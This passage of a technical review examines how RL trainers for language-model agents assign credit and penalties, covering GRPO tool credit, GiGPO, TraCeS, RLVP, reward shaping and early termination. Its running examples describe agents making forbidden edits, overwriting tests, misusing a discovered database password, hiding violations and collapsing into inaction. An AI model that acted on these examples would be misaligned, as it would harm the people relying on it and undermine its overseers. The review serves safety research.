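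The analysis uses a variant of GRPO that computes the group's mean and standard deviation over turns, where a turn is one output of the model. A trajectory with ten turns therefore counts ten times. Let $m_i$ be the number of tokens in trajectory $i$ that belong to tool calls, $M$ the total number of turns in the group and $N$ the total number of generated tokens. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the group contains both, the aggregate tool credit is

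$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac1N\sum_i m_iA_i=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards over turns, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool tokens per turn in successful and failed trajectories. The formula follows because normalization makes the advantages sum to zero over turns. Any kind of token that appears more often per turn in failed trajectories therefore has a negative total advantage.

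Suppose four rollouts succeed and four fail, each with ten turns, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. If the successes contain 50 tool tokens per turn and the failures 80, the advantages summed over all tool tokens are 2,000 − 3,200 = −1,200. The success rate affects the size of this total but not its sign, so tool calls can receive net negative credit even when most rollouts succeed.

Averaging over all tokens at once can make the total tool credit more negative. The objective in the first section averages within each trajectory before averaging across trajectories, so long and short ones count equally. Many agent trainers instead sum over all tokens and divide by their number (a token mean), which gives long trajectories more weight. Suppose a success has 1,000 tokens, 30 percent of them in tool calls, and a failure has 3,000 tokens, 20 percent in tool calls. With equal weights, the tool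 credit is (0.30 − 0.20)/2 = +0.05. With a token mean, it is (300 − 600)/4,000 = −0.075. In general, switching to a token mean changes the tool credit by the covariance between a trajectory's length and its tool credit per token, divided by the average length.

The paper's measurements of these quantities come from training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a Python tool. Total tool credit was negative in 8.2 percent of 500 batches with equal trajectory weights and in 80.8 percent with the token mean. Switching from equal weights to the token mean turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of batches and from negative to positive in 1 percent.

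Failed trajectories were long partly because the model retried tool calls. In an evaluation at the end of training, it called a tool again in the next turn after 89.4 percent of failed first calls and 11.9 percent of successful ones. If the final answer is wrong, a retry that fixes an earlier error gets the same negative advantage as the error.

During the same run, accuracy rose to 39.0 percent by step 200 and then fell to 26.6 percent by step 500, below the 35 percent of a model trained without tools. Negative tool credit is a plausible cause, but $C_{\text{tool}}$ sums the coefficients on tokens and does not measure how far their probabilities move. If the model was nearly certain to write a token, that token's probability hardly changes, whatever its coefficient. The share of rollouts that used the tool rose slightly, from 68 percent in the first 200 steps to 72 percent in the rest, while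 the share of calls that executed without error fell from 69 to 48 percent.

Better evidence comes from the paper's correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment. It has three parts:

- If the mean advantage on tool-call tokens is negative for a prompt, the trainer adds a constant to all of them that brings the mean up to zero. In the example with 50 and 80 tokens per turn, the constant is 1,200/5,200 = 0.23, so tool tokens in successes go to +1.23 and those in failures to −0.77.
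- The trainer compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered directly, and adjusts only the tokens that open a tool call or an answer.
- The trainer stores tool calls from successful rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 33.2 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9 to 43.5 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8 to 67.2 percent. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the smaller model's mathematics average by 2.7 to 3.0 points, and removing the constant that cancels negative tool credit lowered it by 3.0. The paper does not report how much results vary between training seeds, and its largest model has 7 billion parameters.

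None of these experiments included a violation penalty, so applying the result to penalties is an inference, though the formula supports it. For rewards other than 0 and 1, the paper shows that tool credit is negative exactly when tool tokens per turn have a negative covariance with the reward. A penalty lowers the reward of violating trajectories, so it lowers this covariance if those trajectories are also tool-heavy. They often will be, because every call is another chance to break a rule. If each call has a 1 percent chance of a violation, an agent that makes 10 calls breaks the rule in about 10 percent of trajectories, and one that makes 40 calls does so in about 33 percent.

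In the running example, suppose the three violating rollouts made 40 calls each and the five clean ones 20 each, with the same number of tokens per call. The advantages over all 220 calls add up to +20 without a penalty and −46 with λ = 1, although only three calls broke the rule. Some of this pressure against making calls is legitimate, since an agent that does less also violates less. But it can also discourage useful calls, such as running tests, when the trainer only wanted the agent to stay in its directory.

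The paper's first correction would add 0.21 to every tool call in this group, raising the advantage of the forbidden edits in rollouts 1 and 2 from −0.21 to zero. A trainer who uses this correction should exclude those edits from it, which again requires identifying them.

### Finding the step that changed the outcome

Most methods for locating the responsible step look for calls that affected task success. Their developers have not tested them on violations, which matters because a violation can help the agent succeed.

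The most direct approach is to compare different actions taken from the same situation. Doing this for every step would normally require many extra rollouts. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the cost by searching the existing group for states that occur more than once. Their method, GiGPO, takes the recorded states, actions and rewards as its inputs and works as follows:

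1. It computes the ordinary advantage of each trajectory within its group.
2. It collects all actions that the agent took from an identical state, in any of the rollouts.
3. For each of these actions it computes the discounted return, $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, in which a reward counts for less the further away it is.
4. It subtracts the average return for that state, with or without dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the trajectory's advantage.

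Suppose an agent opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another rollout, the agent goes from the same results page to the next page and fails. GiGPO ranks opening the right product first, opening the wrong one second because success came later, and going to the next page last.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, from GRPO's 77.6 percent to about 90 percent. On WebShop, success rose from 66.1 to 75.2 percent. The extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. More than 65 percent of states in ALFWorld occurred more than once, which gave the method plenty to compare. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. States may seldom recur for agents that search large document collections. When Tao and colleagues used a version of GiGPO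 as a baseline on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, it scored 27.7 percent with a 4-billion-parameter model, below GRPO's 30.0 percent.

To compare the forbidden edit with an alternative, GiGPO would need another rollout that reached the same repository state and did something else. Suppose rollouts 1, 3 and 6 all reached that state just before call 12, then rollout 1 made the edit while rollouts 3 and 6 opened the faulty function. With λ = 1 and no discounting, their returns are 0, 1 and 0, so the edit scores 0.33 below the average for that state, and opening the function averages 0.17 above it. The penalty would also cancel in the step comparison for later calls if the recorded state includes file contents, because rollout 1 could then match only rollouts with the same edit, and all of them carry the penalty. However, GiGPO also keeps the trajectory-level advantage,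 which would still spread the penalty over all 40 calls.

Discounting weakens deductions made at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.95, a deduction after call 40 counts for only 24 percent of its full value at call 12. A violating rollout that fails would therefore look less bad the longer it lasted.

Tao and colleagues remove the need for repeated states. Their method takes one trajectory, the known correct answer, and a frozen copy of the model from before training. After each tool call, the frozen model computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the correct answer given everything in the trajectory so far. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, with ε = 0.1, and the next tool call earns

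$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns a credit of log 2, or 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. A call that adds no evidence earns zero, and one that makes the answer less predictable earns negative credit. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so the agent cannot earn more by padding the trajectory with useless calls.

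A search may return only a list of links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one. The method therefore averages the credit for each call with that of the next two, giving later calls less weight, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from GRPO's 30.0 percent to 35.6, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 36.4 to 42.6. With the longest window tested, the smaller model scored 28.9, lower than with no step credit. Each of these ablation results comes from a single training run.

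The method requires a short answer that the trainer already knows. Tao and colleagues doubt that the same probe would work for the multi-file patches that coding agents produce. The method might also reward violations, though this is an inference they did not test. When an agent breaks a rule by opening a file that contains the answer, the answer becomes much more predictable, so that call could earn the highest credit in the trajectory.

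A language model can also read the finished trajectory and say where it went wrong. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, have the agent's own model do this, with checks on what it reports. The inputs are the trajectory, its outcome and a fixed list of error types, which the researchers built from a stronger model's diagnoses. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model writes three diagnoses of each trajectory. Each entry names an error type and a step, and quotes text from that step.
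2. A program rejects the entry unless the step exists and contains the exact quote.
3. A regression compares successful and failed rollouts of the same task to estimate how strongly each error type goes with failure. This sets the error's price. Types that do not go with failure have a price of zero.
4. The trainer turns the prices into a total penalty for the trajectory and divides it among the cited steps. If the total is 0.3 and two steps contain errors priced at 1 and 0.5, they lose 0.2 and 0.1.

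The penalties then enter a two-level comparison based on GiGPO's. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 91.0 percent success, compared with 80.6 percent for GiGPO and 71.6 percent for GRPO from the same starting checkpoint. On search questions that took at most four steps, this method did worse than both.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the methods penalized the right step. A separate language model marked the decisive error in each of 300 failed trajectories, and the researchers ranked each trajectory's steps by penalty. They then averaged 1/rank of the marked step, allowing an error of one step, so a perfect method would score 1. Their method scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. The step their method penalized most was exactly the marked one in 82 of the 300 trajectories, compared with 21 for GiGPO. GiGPO's high success rates therefore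 do not show that it identifies the decisive error.

Self-diagnosis is also unreliable. Before reinforcement learning, the model placed the main error within two steps of the reference 48 percent of the time, short of the researchers' target of 60 percent. The quote check confirms that the quoted text exists, but not that it was a mistake. The researchers exclude the diagnosis text from the policy update, so the model receives no direct reward for reporting fewer errors.

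A trainer would have to change two features of the method before using it for violations. The first is its use of a regression on success to set penalties. In the running example, the violating rollouts succeed more often than the clean ones, so the regression would tend to treat the forbidden edit as helpful and give it a penalty of zero. The trainer would have to set that penalty by hand. The second is a cap that keeps the total penalty below the gap between success and failure, so that a penalized success still scores above a failure. That makes sense for clumsy but legitimate work. For violations, though, the cap, like keeping λ below 1, means that a success that broke the rule always outscores an honest failure.

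### Learning the step from labels on violations

If the trainer's labels concern the violation itself, the method no longer has to infer blame from task success. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, start from labels that state only whether a trajectory, or its first part, has stayed within an unknown safety limit. A neural network reads the trajectory one step at a time and assigns each step a factor $\hat P_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that no violation has occurred yet:

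$$\hat P(\text{no violation})=\prod_t \hat P_t,\qquad \tilde C_t=-\log\hat P_t$$

Training adjusts the factors until their products match the labels. The cost $\tilde C_t$ is then the penalty for each step. If the network gave call 12, the forbidden edit, a factor of 0.05 and the other 39 calls 0.99 each, the penalty would be 3.0 for the edit and 0.01 for every other call. The network can learn this distinction because ordinary calls, such as running the tests, also appear in accepted trajectories and so don't help explain a rejection. If the agent always ran a harmless command just before breaking the rule, and never otherwise, the network could not tell from the labels which of the two caused the rejection.

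The method then limits the expected total of these costs instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The trainer chooses what share of trajectories should be acceptable, which is 90 percent in the main experiments. For 90 percent, the limit is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, and an adjustable multiplier enforces it.

This is the only one of the four locating methods that has been tested on violations, and the tests used simulated robots, not language models. Low and colleagues set a hidden limit of 25 on the accumulated cost of unsafe behavior. Their method kept the average cost below this limit on all eight tasks in the main comparison, while a simpler network that also learned from labels alone exceeded it on five. The estimated cost usually peaked close to the step at which the robot crossed the limit, and it stayed low during steps with no true cost.

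Most of these results relied on labels at intermediate points, for example every 20 steps. With one label at the end of each episode, as an end-of-episode detector provides, the cost exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks tested and averaged 50.8 on one of them. Wrong labels hurt some tasks more than others. On a hopping robot trained with 1,000 labeled trajectories, the average cost rose from 18.0 with correct labels to 33.9 with 5 percent of labels wrong and 49.0 with 20 percent wrong. On the other three tasks in that test, the cost stayed near or below the limit.

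The method also assumes that later actions can never undo a violation. No factor can exceed 1, so the agent cannot reduce the penalty by reverting the forbidden edit, just as it cannot under a flat penalty. This is right for a rule about leaking a password, but it may be too strict for an edit that the agent can reverse.

If the detector can judge partial trajectories, the same assumption lets the trainer find the first violation with few checks. If the first 20 calls are clean and the full 40 are not, the first violation lies between calls 21 and 40, and a check at call 30 narrows the range again. Six checks are enough for 40 calls. If the detector misjudges a partial trajectory, the search can continue in the wrong half, so the trainer should also check the calls on either side of the step it finds.

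## Attaching the penalty to the offending action

A trainer who knows which step broke the rule can penalize that step instead of the whole trajectory. The term "per-action penalty" is used for two designs. An action-only penalty lowers the advantage only for the tokens in the offending action. A reward-to-go penalty lowers the return of the offending step and every step before it, including those that led to the violation. The difference matters most when an agent sets up a violation long before committing it.

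### A credential found at step 12 and misused at step 30

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps. At step 12 it opens a configuration file and finds a database password. At step 30 it uses the password to change customer records that its instructions put off limits. Let $v_k$ be 1 if step $k$ breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Leaving out baselines for the penalty, the two designs give step $k$ these advantages:

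$$A_k^{\text{action-only}}=A^{\text{task}}-\lambda v_k,\qquad A_k^{\text{to-go}}=A^{\text{task}}-\lambda\sum_{l\ge k}\gamma^{\,l-k}v_l$$

Here $A^{\text{task}}$ is the trajectory's advantage from the task reward, and γ is the discount factor. The table shows how much each design subtracts.

| Step | End-of-episode | Reward-to-go, γ = 1 | Reward-to-go, γ = 0.9 | Action-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
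| 1 | λ | λ | 0.05λ | 0 |
| 12 (finds the password) | λ | λ | 0.15λ | 0 |
| 29 | λ | λ | 0.90λ | 0 |
| 30 (misuses it) | λ | λ | λ | λ |
| 31 to 40 | λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over many trajectories, the undiscounted reward-to-go penalty again assigns blame only to the steps that made the misuse more likely. If the agent opens the configuration file in one run out of ten, and misuses the password in 40 percent of those runs, then opening the file raises the chance of misuse from 4 to 40 percent. On average, opening the file receives blame of 0.36λ and the misuse itself receives 0.6λ. With γ = 0.9, the blame on opening the file shrinks to about 0.05λ, so even a seemingly mild discount factor can make a reward-to-go penalty nearly action-only.

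Whether step 12 should be penalized depends on why the agent opened the file. If it needed the password for a permitted query, the reward-to-go penalty discourages a legitimate step. If it was collecting credentials it had no use for, the action-only penalty doesn't discourage that, and the trainer has to write a separate rule against it. Leaving step 12 unpenalized does little harm if training eliminates the misuse at step 30, because the agent then finds the password but doesn't misuse it. It matters more when λ is too small to stop the misuse or when the detector often misses it.

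The two designs don't penalize steps 31 to 40. This avoids a problem with the end-of-episode penalty, which can discourage an agent from reporting its own violation. If the agent confesses at step 31 and the detector then assigns the penalty to step 30, the confession is not penalized. However, neither design rewards the agent for undoing the damage.

In the repair example, suppose the trainer subtracts 0.5 from the normalized advantage of each forbidden edit. The edits in rollouts 1 and 2 drop from +1 to +0.5, the edit in rollout 5 drops from −1 to −1.5, and every other token keeps its advantage of +1 or −1. If all three edits were the same command, their advantages sum to −0.5 and the command becomes less likely. An edit that occurs only in successful rollouts still needs a penalty above 1 to become less likely. Raising this penalty leaves the advantage of the clean failures at −1, whereas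 an end-of-episode penalty of 2 raised it to +0.26.

### How existing agent trainers place step penalties

*TreeFlex* (2026), a method for agents that navigate a tree of their own earlier attempts, uses action-only penalties. On search tasks, it penalizes failed actions and retrievals outside the assigned scope, applying only the larger penalty if two fall on the same token. It applies penalties only in rollouts that succeed, so in the repair example it would penalize the edits in rollouts 1 and 2 but not the one in rollout 5. Skipping failed rollouts seems sensible for wasteful actions, since those rollouts usually have a negative advantage already. For violations, however, it means the agent would learn nothing about the rule from a group in which every rollout fails.

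Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, put a penalty into the discounted return instead. Their agent loses reward whenever a step produces an observation that has already appeared in the episode. If all impossible actions return the same error message, the agent loses reward for every one after the first, even if the actions differ. This discourages loops and impossible actions without anyone having to list them. But the first failure isn't penalized, so the method is unsuitable for a rule that the agent must not break even once.

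Reward-to-go also has to work with group comparisons. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) samples a new group at every turn, so the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing rewards at the same turn number across complete rollouts. It then sums the normalized rewards from each turn onward and adds the normalized task outcome. This takes little compute, but turn 12 of one rollout may have little in common with turn 12 of another.

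The paper's experiments on airline customer service show how a step reward can have the wrong sign in training. The first design gave each read-only lookup a reward of 0.3, because lookups are necessary for the work. In failed rollouts, the lookup's own advantage was about +0.05 and the outcome's was about −0.87, so the update still discouraged lookups. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards passed 54 percent of test tasks, compared with 68 percent with only an outcome reward. But the paper attributes about 70 percent of that gap to different learning rates, so the reward design accounts for perhaps 4 of the 14 points.

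Modecrua and colleagues then set the reward for each kind of call according to how strongly it correlated with success. They gave lookups a reward of 0, and gave −0.1 to calls that changed the database in ways the reference solution did not. With further changes, the model reached 69.5 percent. Like Zhu and colleagues' error penalties, these rewards depend on success, so they would be wrong for a violation that helps the agent succeed.

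### RLVP: a penalty and a matching credit

Li and Shi's *RLVP* is the most detailed test of action-only penalties for language-model agents. It comes from Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for customers. Such an assistant must respect business hours and not keep calling someone who doesn't answer, but breaking these rules can make it look more successful. Li and Shi argue that environments are much better at detecting bad moves than at confirming progress, so trainers should use automatic checks mainly for penalties. They tested the idea on simulated tasks, not live calls.

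RLVP's rule engine keeps track of what the rules require at each point. In the file tasks, for example, the agent must read a file before overwriting it and test a change before submitting it. Training then works as follows:

1. When an action breaks a rule, the trainer puts −λ on the tokens of that action.
2. When an action meets a pending requirement, such as running the tests after an edit, its tokens receive a credit of +β.
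3. The trainer normalizes these penalties and credits separately from the task reward, then combines the two.
4. At the start of training, a few scripted demonstrations show the agent the compliant behavior.
5. Once the agent follows the rules reliably, the trainer can gradually reduce the penalties and credits to zero.

The last step is safe only if breaking the rule doesn't help with the task. In the repair example it does help, so the trainer should keep the penalty.

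On TerminalBench, a benchmark of system-administration tasks in a shell, Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B with five random seeds per method. Agents trained with RLVP broke the rules 0.66 times per episode, compared with 3.71 times for agents trained only on the outcome. The RLVP agents also took about 13 productive actions per episode, versus about 4 for the others, so they were not avoiding violations by doing less. Some of that increase may come directly from the credit, which rewards some kinds of productive action.

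The success rates were 0.097 with RLVP and 0.122 without. Both are close to zero, so the experiment can't show how much following the rules would lower the success rate of an agent that solves most of its tasks. The penalty could prevent a strong agent from using an effective shortcut, but that effect would hardly be visible in a model that fails nine times out of ten. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation.

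The same problem was more extreme in a second experiment, on software repair, where an 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially no bugs with either method. With outcome-only training, the model stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode, while the two RLVP runs reached 6.5 and 11.4. The RLVP agents also repeated failed commands less often and made fewer untested edits. The penalty could produce these changes because it differed between rollouts that had all failed.

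### The four design rules and their evidence

Li and Shi draw four rules from these and several smaller experiments.

The first is to penalize actions that a program can identify with certainty and that the task reward does not already score, and to attach the penalty to the tokens responsible. The paper tests this placement on a chain of four file operations that the untrained model completed about 8 percent of the time. Folding the same penalties and credits into the trajectory's total reward doubled the number of episodes needed to reach the target success rate. This is the paper's most direct comparison of placements, but it measures how fast the agent learned the task, not how often it broke the rules.

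The second rule is to keep the task reward as the agent's main reason to act and use the penalty only to steer the agent. The third is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative. In the file task, removing the credit left more updates without a signal and lowered the final success rate.

The fourth has two parts: the agent must sometimes comply already, and it must not be able to game the check. For the first part, Li and Shi built a task in which a write to a protected file reports success but takes effect only if the agent has read an access-control file and requested access. The untrained model never read that file, even when its prompt stated the rule. Every method based on reward alone ended with zero success, because there was no compliant behavior to reinforce. After a single scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new task.

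For the second part, Li and Shi replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgment of its actions in a customer-service task. This critic found every violation that the engine found and raised false alarms only about 6 percent of the time. But training with it left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the engine, and produced no task success. Training with the engine gave an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 across three seeds, roughly what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. These figures are hard to reconcile with Li and Shi's description of the engine as decisive on every seed.

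Gradually removing the penalties and credits also mattered in the file task. When Li and Shi left them in place, the agents drifted towards excessive compliance and longer episodes.

Li and Shi wrote most of the rules by hand, which limits the method to rules that someone has thought of and can express as a program. In one test on the file task, however, three general rules worked almost as well as the hand-written ones. They relied only on the environment's error codes and on whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. They would not cover a rule such as "edit only this directory", which depends on the task's instructions. Li and Shi had a coding agent, Claude Code, carry out the planning, experiments and writing under their direction.

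### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

A penalty lowers the probability of one action without specifying what should replace it. Suppose an agent asked to change a file edits it without reading it 60 percent of the time, gives up 39 percent of the time, and reads it first 1 percent of the time. If training eliminates the first option and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, the agent will give up 97.5 percent of the time. In practice it may give up even more often, because a policy-gradient update that makes one action less likely tends to give the largest increases to the alternatives that were already most likely. The matching credit counters this by rewarding the agent for reading the file instead of giving up.

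Li and Shi produced the extreme case in theorem proving by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with a penalty for each proof step that caused an error and no task reward or credit. The easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt a proof, and success fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. When they added a credit for progress, two seeds still collapsed and the third reached perfect success. Three other reward schemes, none with a penalty, did not collapse on any seed.

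A result from airline customer service is more worrying because the agent still received a task reward, which few trainers would remove. Li and Shi tried general rules, such as confirming with the customer before a risky tool call, and within a few iterations the agent stopped making risky calls. Rules derived from the airline's own policy avoided this collapse because following them helped the agent complete the task, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. The choice of rule can therefore cause inaction even when the penalty is on the right tokens.

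The danger is easier to calculate when the penalty counts towards the trajectory's total. If an agent succeeds with probability $c$ and commits $m$ violations per episode on average, its expected score is $c-\lambda m$. Quitting at once scores 0, so it is the better choice whenever

$$\lambda>\frac{c}{m}$$

With the outcome-only figures from TerminalBench, this threshold is 0.122/3.71 = 0.03, so a penalty above about 3 percent of the task reward would make quitting better than the agent's existing behavior. Acting without violations would score better still, but the agent has to find that behavior first. An action-only penalty doesn't penalize the clean steps in the same episode, which weakens the incentive to quit but doesn't remove it.

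The risk is greatest early in training, when $c$ is low and $m$ is high. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) likewise warns that strong penalties on tool use at this stage can teach a model to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. A trainer can start with a small λ and raise it as the agent improves, or show the agent compliant solutions first, as Li and Shi do. A trainer can also add a small reward for correctly escalating a problem, as *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) does. An agent that lacks the necessary permission then has a better option than breaking the rule or stopping silently.

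### Potential-based shaping and why a violation penalty is different

Reward shaping, an old technique that adds rewards at individual steps, can go wrong in surprising ways. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

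Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards avoid this problem. The trainer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can measure closeness to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Riding towards the goal earns a reward, and riding away gives it back. Over a whole episode with states $s_0,\dots,s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel:

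$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k F(s_k,s_{k+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, every trajectory from the same starting point gets the same total extra reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the extra rewards can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of step reward may make a worse policy look best unless the trainer knows more about the environment. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the final potential must be zero in episodes of finite length.

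A violation penalty in this form would not deter the agent. Suppose the potential is −λ whenever the forbidden file differs from the original and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The agent loses λ when it edits the file and gets λ back if it reverts the edit. If it leaves the edit in place, it still gets λ back at the end of the episode, because the potential has to return to zero. In the earlier example, the edit raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the best policy under the task reward is to make the edit, and no potential-based shaping can change that. A penalty above 0.4 can change it if the agent does not get the penalty back.

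The least-privilege method above makes this choice explicitly. Its reward subtracts up to 0.75 for attempting blocked actions and smaller amounts for forbidden reads and excessive access. According to the paper, these terms are deliberately not potential-based, because they should make the agent prefer actions that need less authority, not just learn the task faster.

Credits for compliance need more care because the trainer usually wants them to guide the agent without becoming a goal. A credit for every file the agent reads would encourage it to keep reading. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated step bonuses can favor longer trajectories, and that even a one-time bonus can change which trajectory scores best. RLVP gives credit only when a requirement is pending, which limits repetition, but its agents still produced longer episodes when the credits stayed on.

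The theorem also depends on where the trainer adds the shaping reward. With reward-to-go and no discounting, the shaping rewards from step $k$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_k)$, which doesn't depend on the action at step $k$ and so works like a baseline. If the trainer puts each potential difference only on the tokens of the action that produced it, later differences don't cancel it, and an action that looks like progress but leads to a dead end keeps its credit. Adding the differences to the trajectory's total has no effect in plain GRPO, because all rollouts of the same task receive the same amount and subtracting the group mean removes it.

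### Ending the episode at the violation

The trainer can also stop the episode as soon as the agent breaks a rule, without deducting any reward. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that an ideal agent never violates the constraint, so it doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. The agent loses whatever reward it would have earned later. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and the agent had a 50 percent chance of doing so within the rules, it loses 0.5 in expected reward. If the chance was 5 percent, it loses only 0.05, but it still can't use the violation to succeed, because the episode ends first. If the violation completes the task at once, as overwriting the test would, the trainer must score the episode as zero.

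In the repair example, rollouts 1, 2 and 5 would stop at the forbidden edit with a reward of 0. The advantages would be the same as when the trainer zeroes the reward for a violation, but rollout 1 would have 12 calls instead of 40. This saves computation and avoids penalizing the 28 later calls. However, GRPO averages over the tokens in each trajectory, so with calls of equal length, each of the 12 remaining calls is penalized 3.3 times as heavily, including the 11 that broke no rule. The agent also gets no practice in reverting or reporting a violation.

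An agent can get more reward by ending the episode early if the remaining steps carry deductions. Suppose the trainer deducts 0.02 per call to keep episodes short, and the agent has 28 calls left and a 40 percent chance of success. Its expected remaining reward is 0.40 − 0.56 = −0.16, so ending the episode through a violation is better than continuing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves more generally that an idealized reward-maximizing agent seeks certain termination if all rewards are negative and avoids it if they are non-negative. A language-model agent can usually also stop by giving a final answer, so per-step deductions encourage quitting even when violations don't end the episode. When violations do end it, committing one becomes no worse than quitting. Deducting reward for the violation at termination fixes this, provided the deduction is larger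 than the loss the agent avoids by stopping.

In a softer version developed for robots, each violation carries a probability δ of forfeiting all later reward, and δ rises with the severity of the violation (*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets*, 2026). In practice, the trainer multiplies rewards by 1 − δ instead of stopping the episode. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) found a flaw in this method, which is that the multiplication also shrinks other penalties. If an action with a penalty of 0.5 also triggers a violation with δ = 0.8, its penalty falls to 0.1. The paper's remedy is to make every reward non-negative, for example by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalizing jerky movement. For a language-model agent that can choose how long to keep going,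 a positive reward at every step could encourage unnecessary steps.

Termination can also make an agent too cautious. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a policy during training. Treating these stops as terminations reduced interventions even with the learned reward set to zero, but the success rate collapsed. The researchers instead treated each stop as a truncation, where the episode ends but the critic still estimates how much reward would have followed. A PPO trainer could do the same, but plain GRPO has no critic.

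The trainer can also let the episode continue and reduce the rewards that follow the violation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for simulated robots, multiplying later rewards by $e^{-\lambda c}$ for each violation of size $c$. With λ = 0.5 and violations of size 1, a success reward of 1 would fall to 0.61 after one violation and 0.37 after two. For a coding agent, this would keep the steps after a violation in the training data and give the agent a reason not to break the rule again. But it would not penalize a violation in a rollout that fails anyway, and a success with a violation would still score higher than a failure without one.

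## How group normalization changes the weight of a penalty

A trainer who sets λ to 0.5 means a violation to cost half as much as a success earns. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the advantage of trajectory $i$ into

$$A_i=\frac{(s_i-p)-\lambda(v_i-q)}{\sigma_r}$$

As before, $s_i$ and $v_i$ mark success and violation, and $p$ and $q$ are the group's shares of each. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives the task reward a weight of $1/\sigma_r$ and the penalty a weight of $\lambda/\sigma_r$, so their ratio within a group is still $\lambda$. But $\sigma_r$ varies between groups and depends on $\lambda$, so the same nominal penalty can dominate the update in one group and have little effect in another.

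### When all rollouts fail or all succeed

Suppose all eight rollouts fail to repair the test, and one of them makes a forbidden edit. The rewards are seven zeros and one −λ, with a standard deviation of 0.33λ. Both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage are now proportional to λ, so it cancels:

$$A_{\text{violating}}=-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{clean}}=+\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

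The violating rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each clean one gets +0.38, whether λ is 0.01 or 1. The result is the same if all eight rollouts succeed. Training software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this rarely changes the advantages much. With a constant of 0.000001, λ would have to fall to about 0.000003 before the advantages halved.

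Groups with uniform outcomes are common. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, all eight outcomes in a group agree with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$. This is below 1 percent when the success rate is 50 percent, but 43 percent when it is 90 percent and 66 percent when it is 95 percent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would have uniform outcomes.

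When all rollouts succeed, the cancellation is mostly helpful. The task reward no longer provides a gradient, and even a tiny penalty discourages the remaining violations at full strength. When all rollouts fail, however, the update also reinforces the seven clean failures, and choosing a smaller λ doesn't weaken this effect. Gradually reducing the penalty during training doesn't help either, because its effect in these groups stays the same until the penalty is practically zero.

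### When some rollouts succeed and others fail

In a mixed group, the standard deviation comes from the task reward and the penalty together. Li and Shi break down the variance for a reward with an added credit. For a deduction, the covariance term changes sign:

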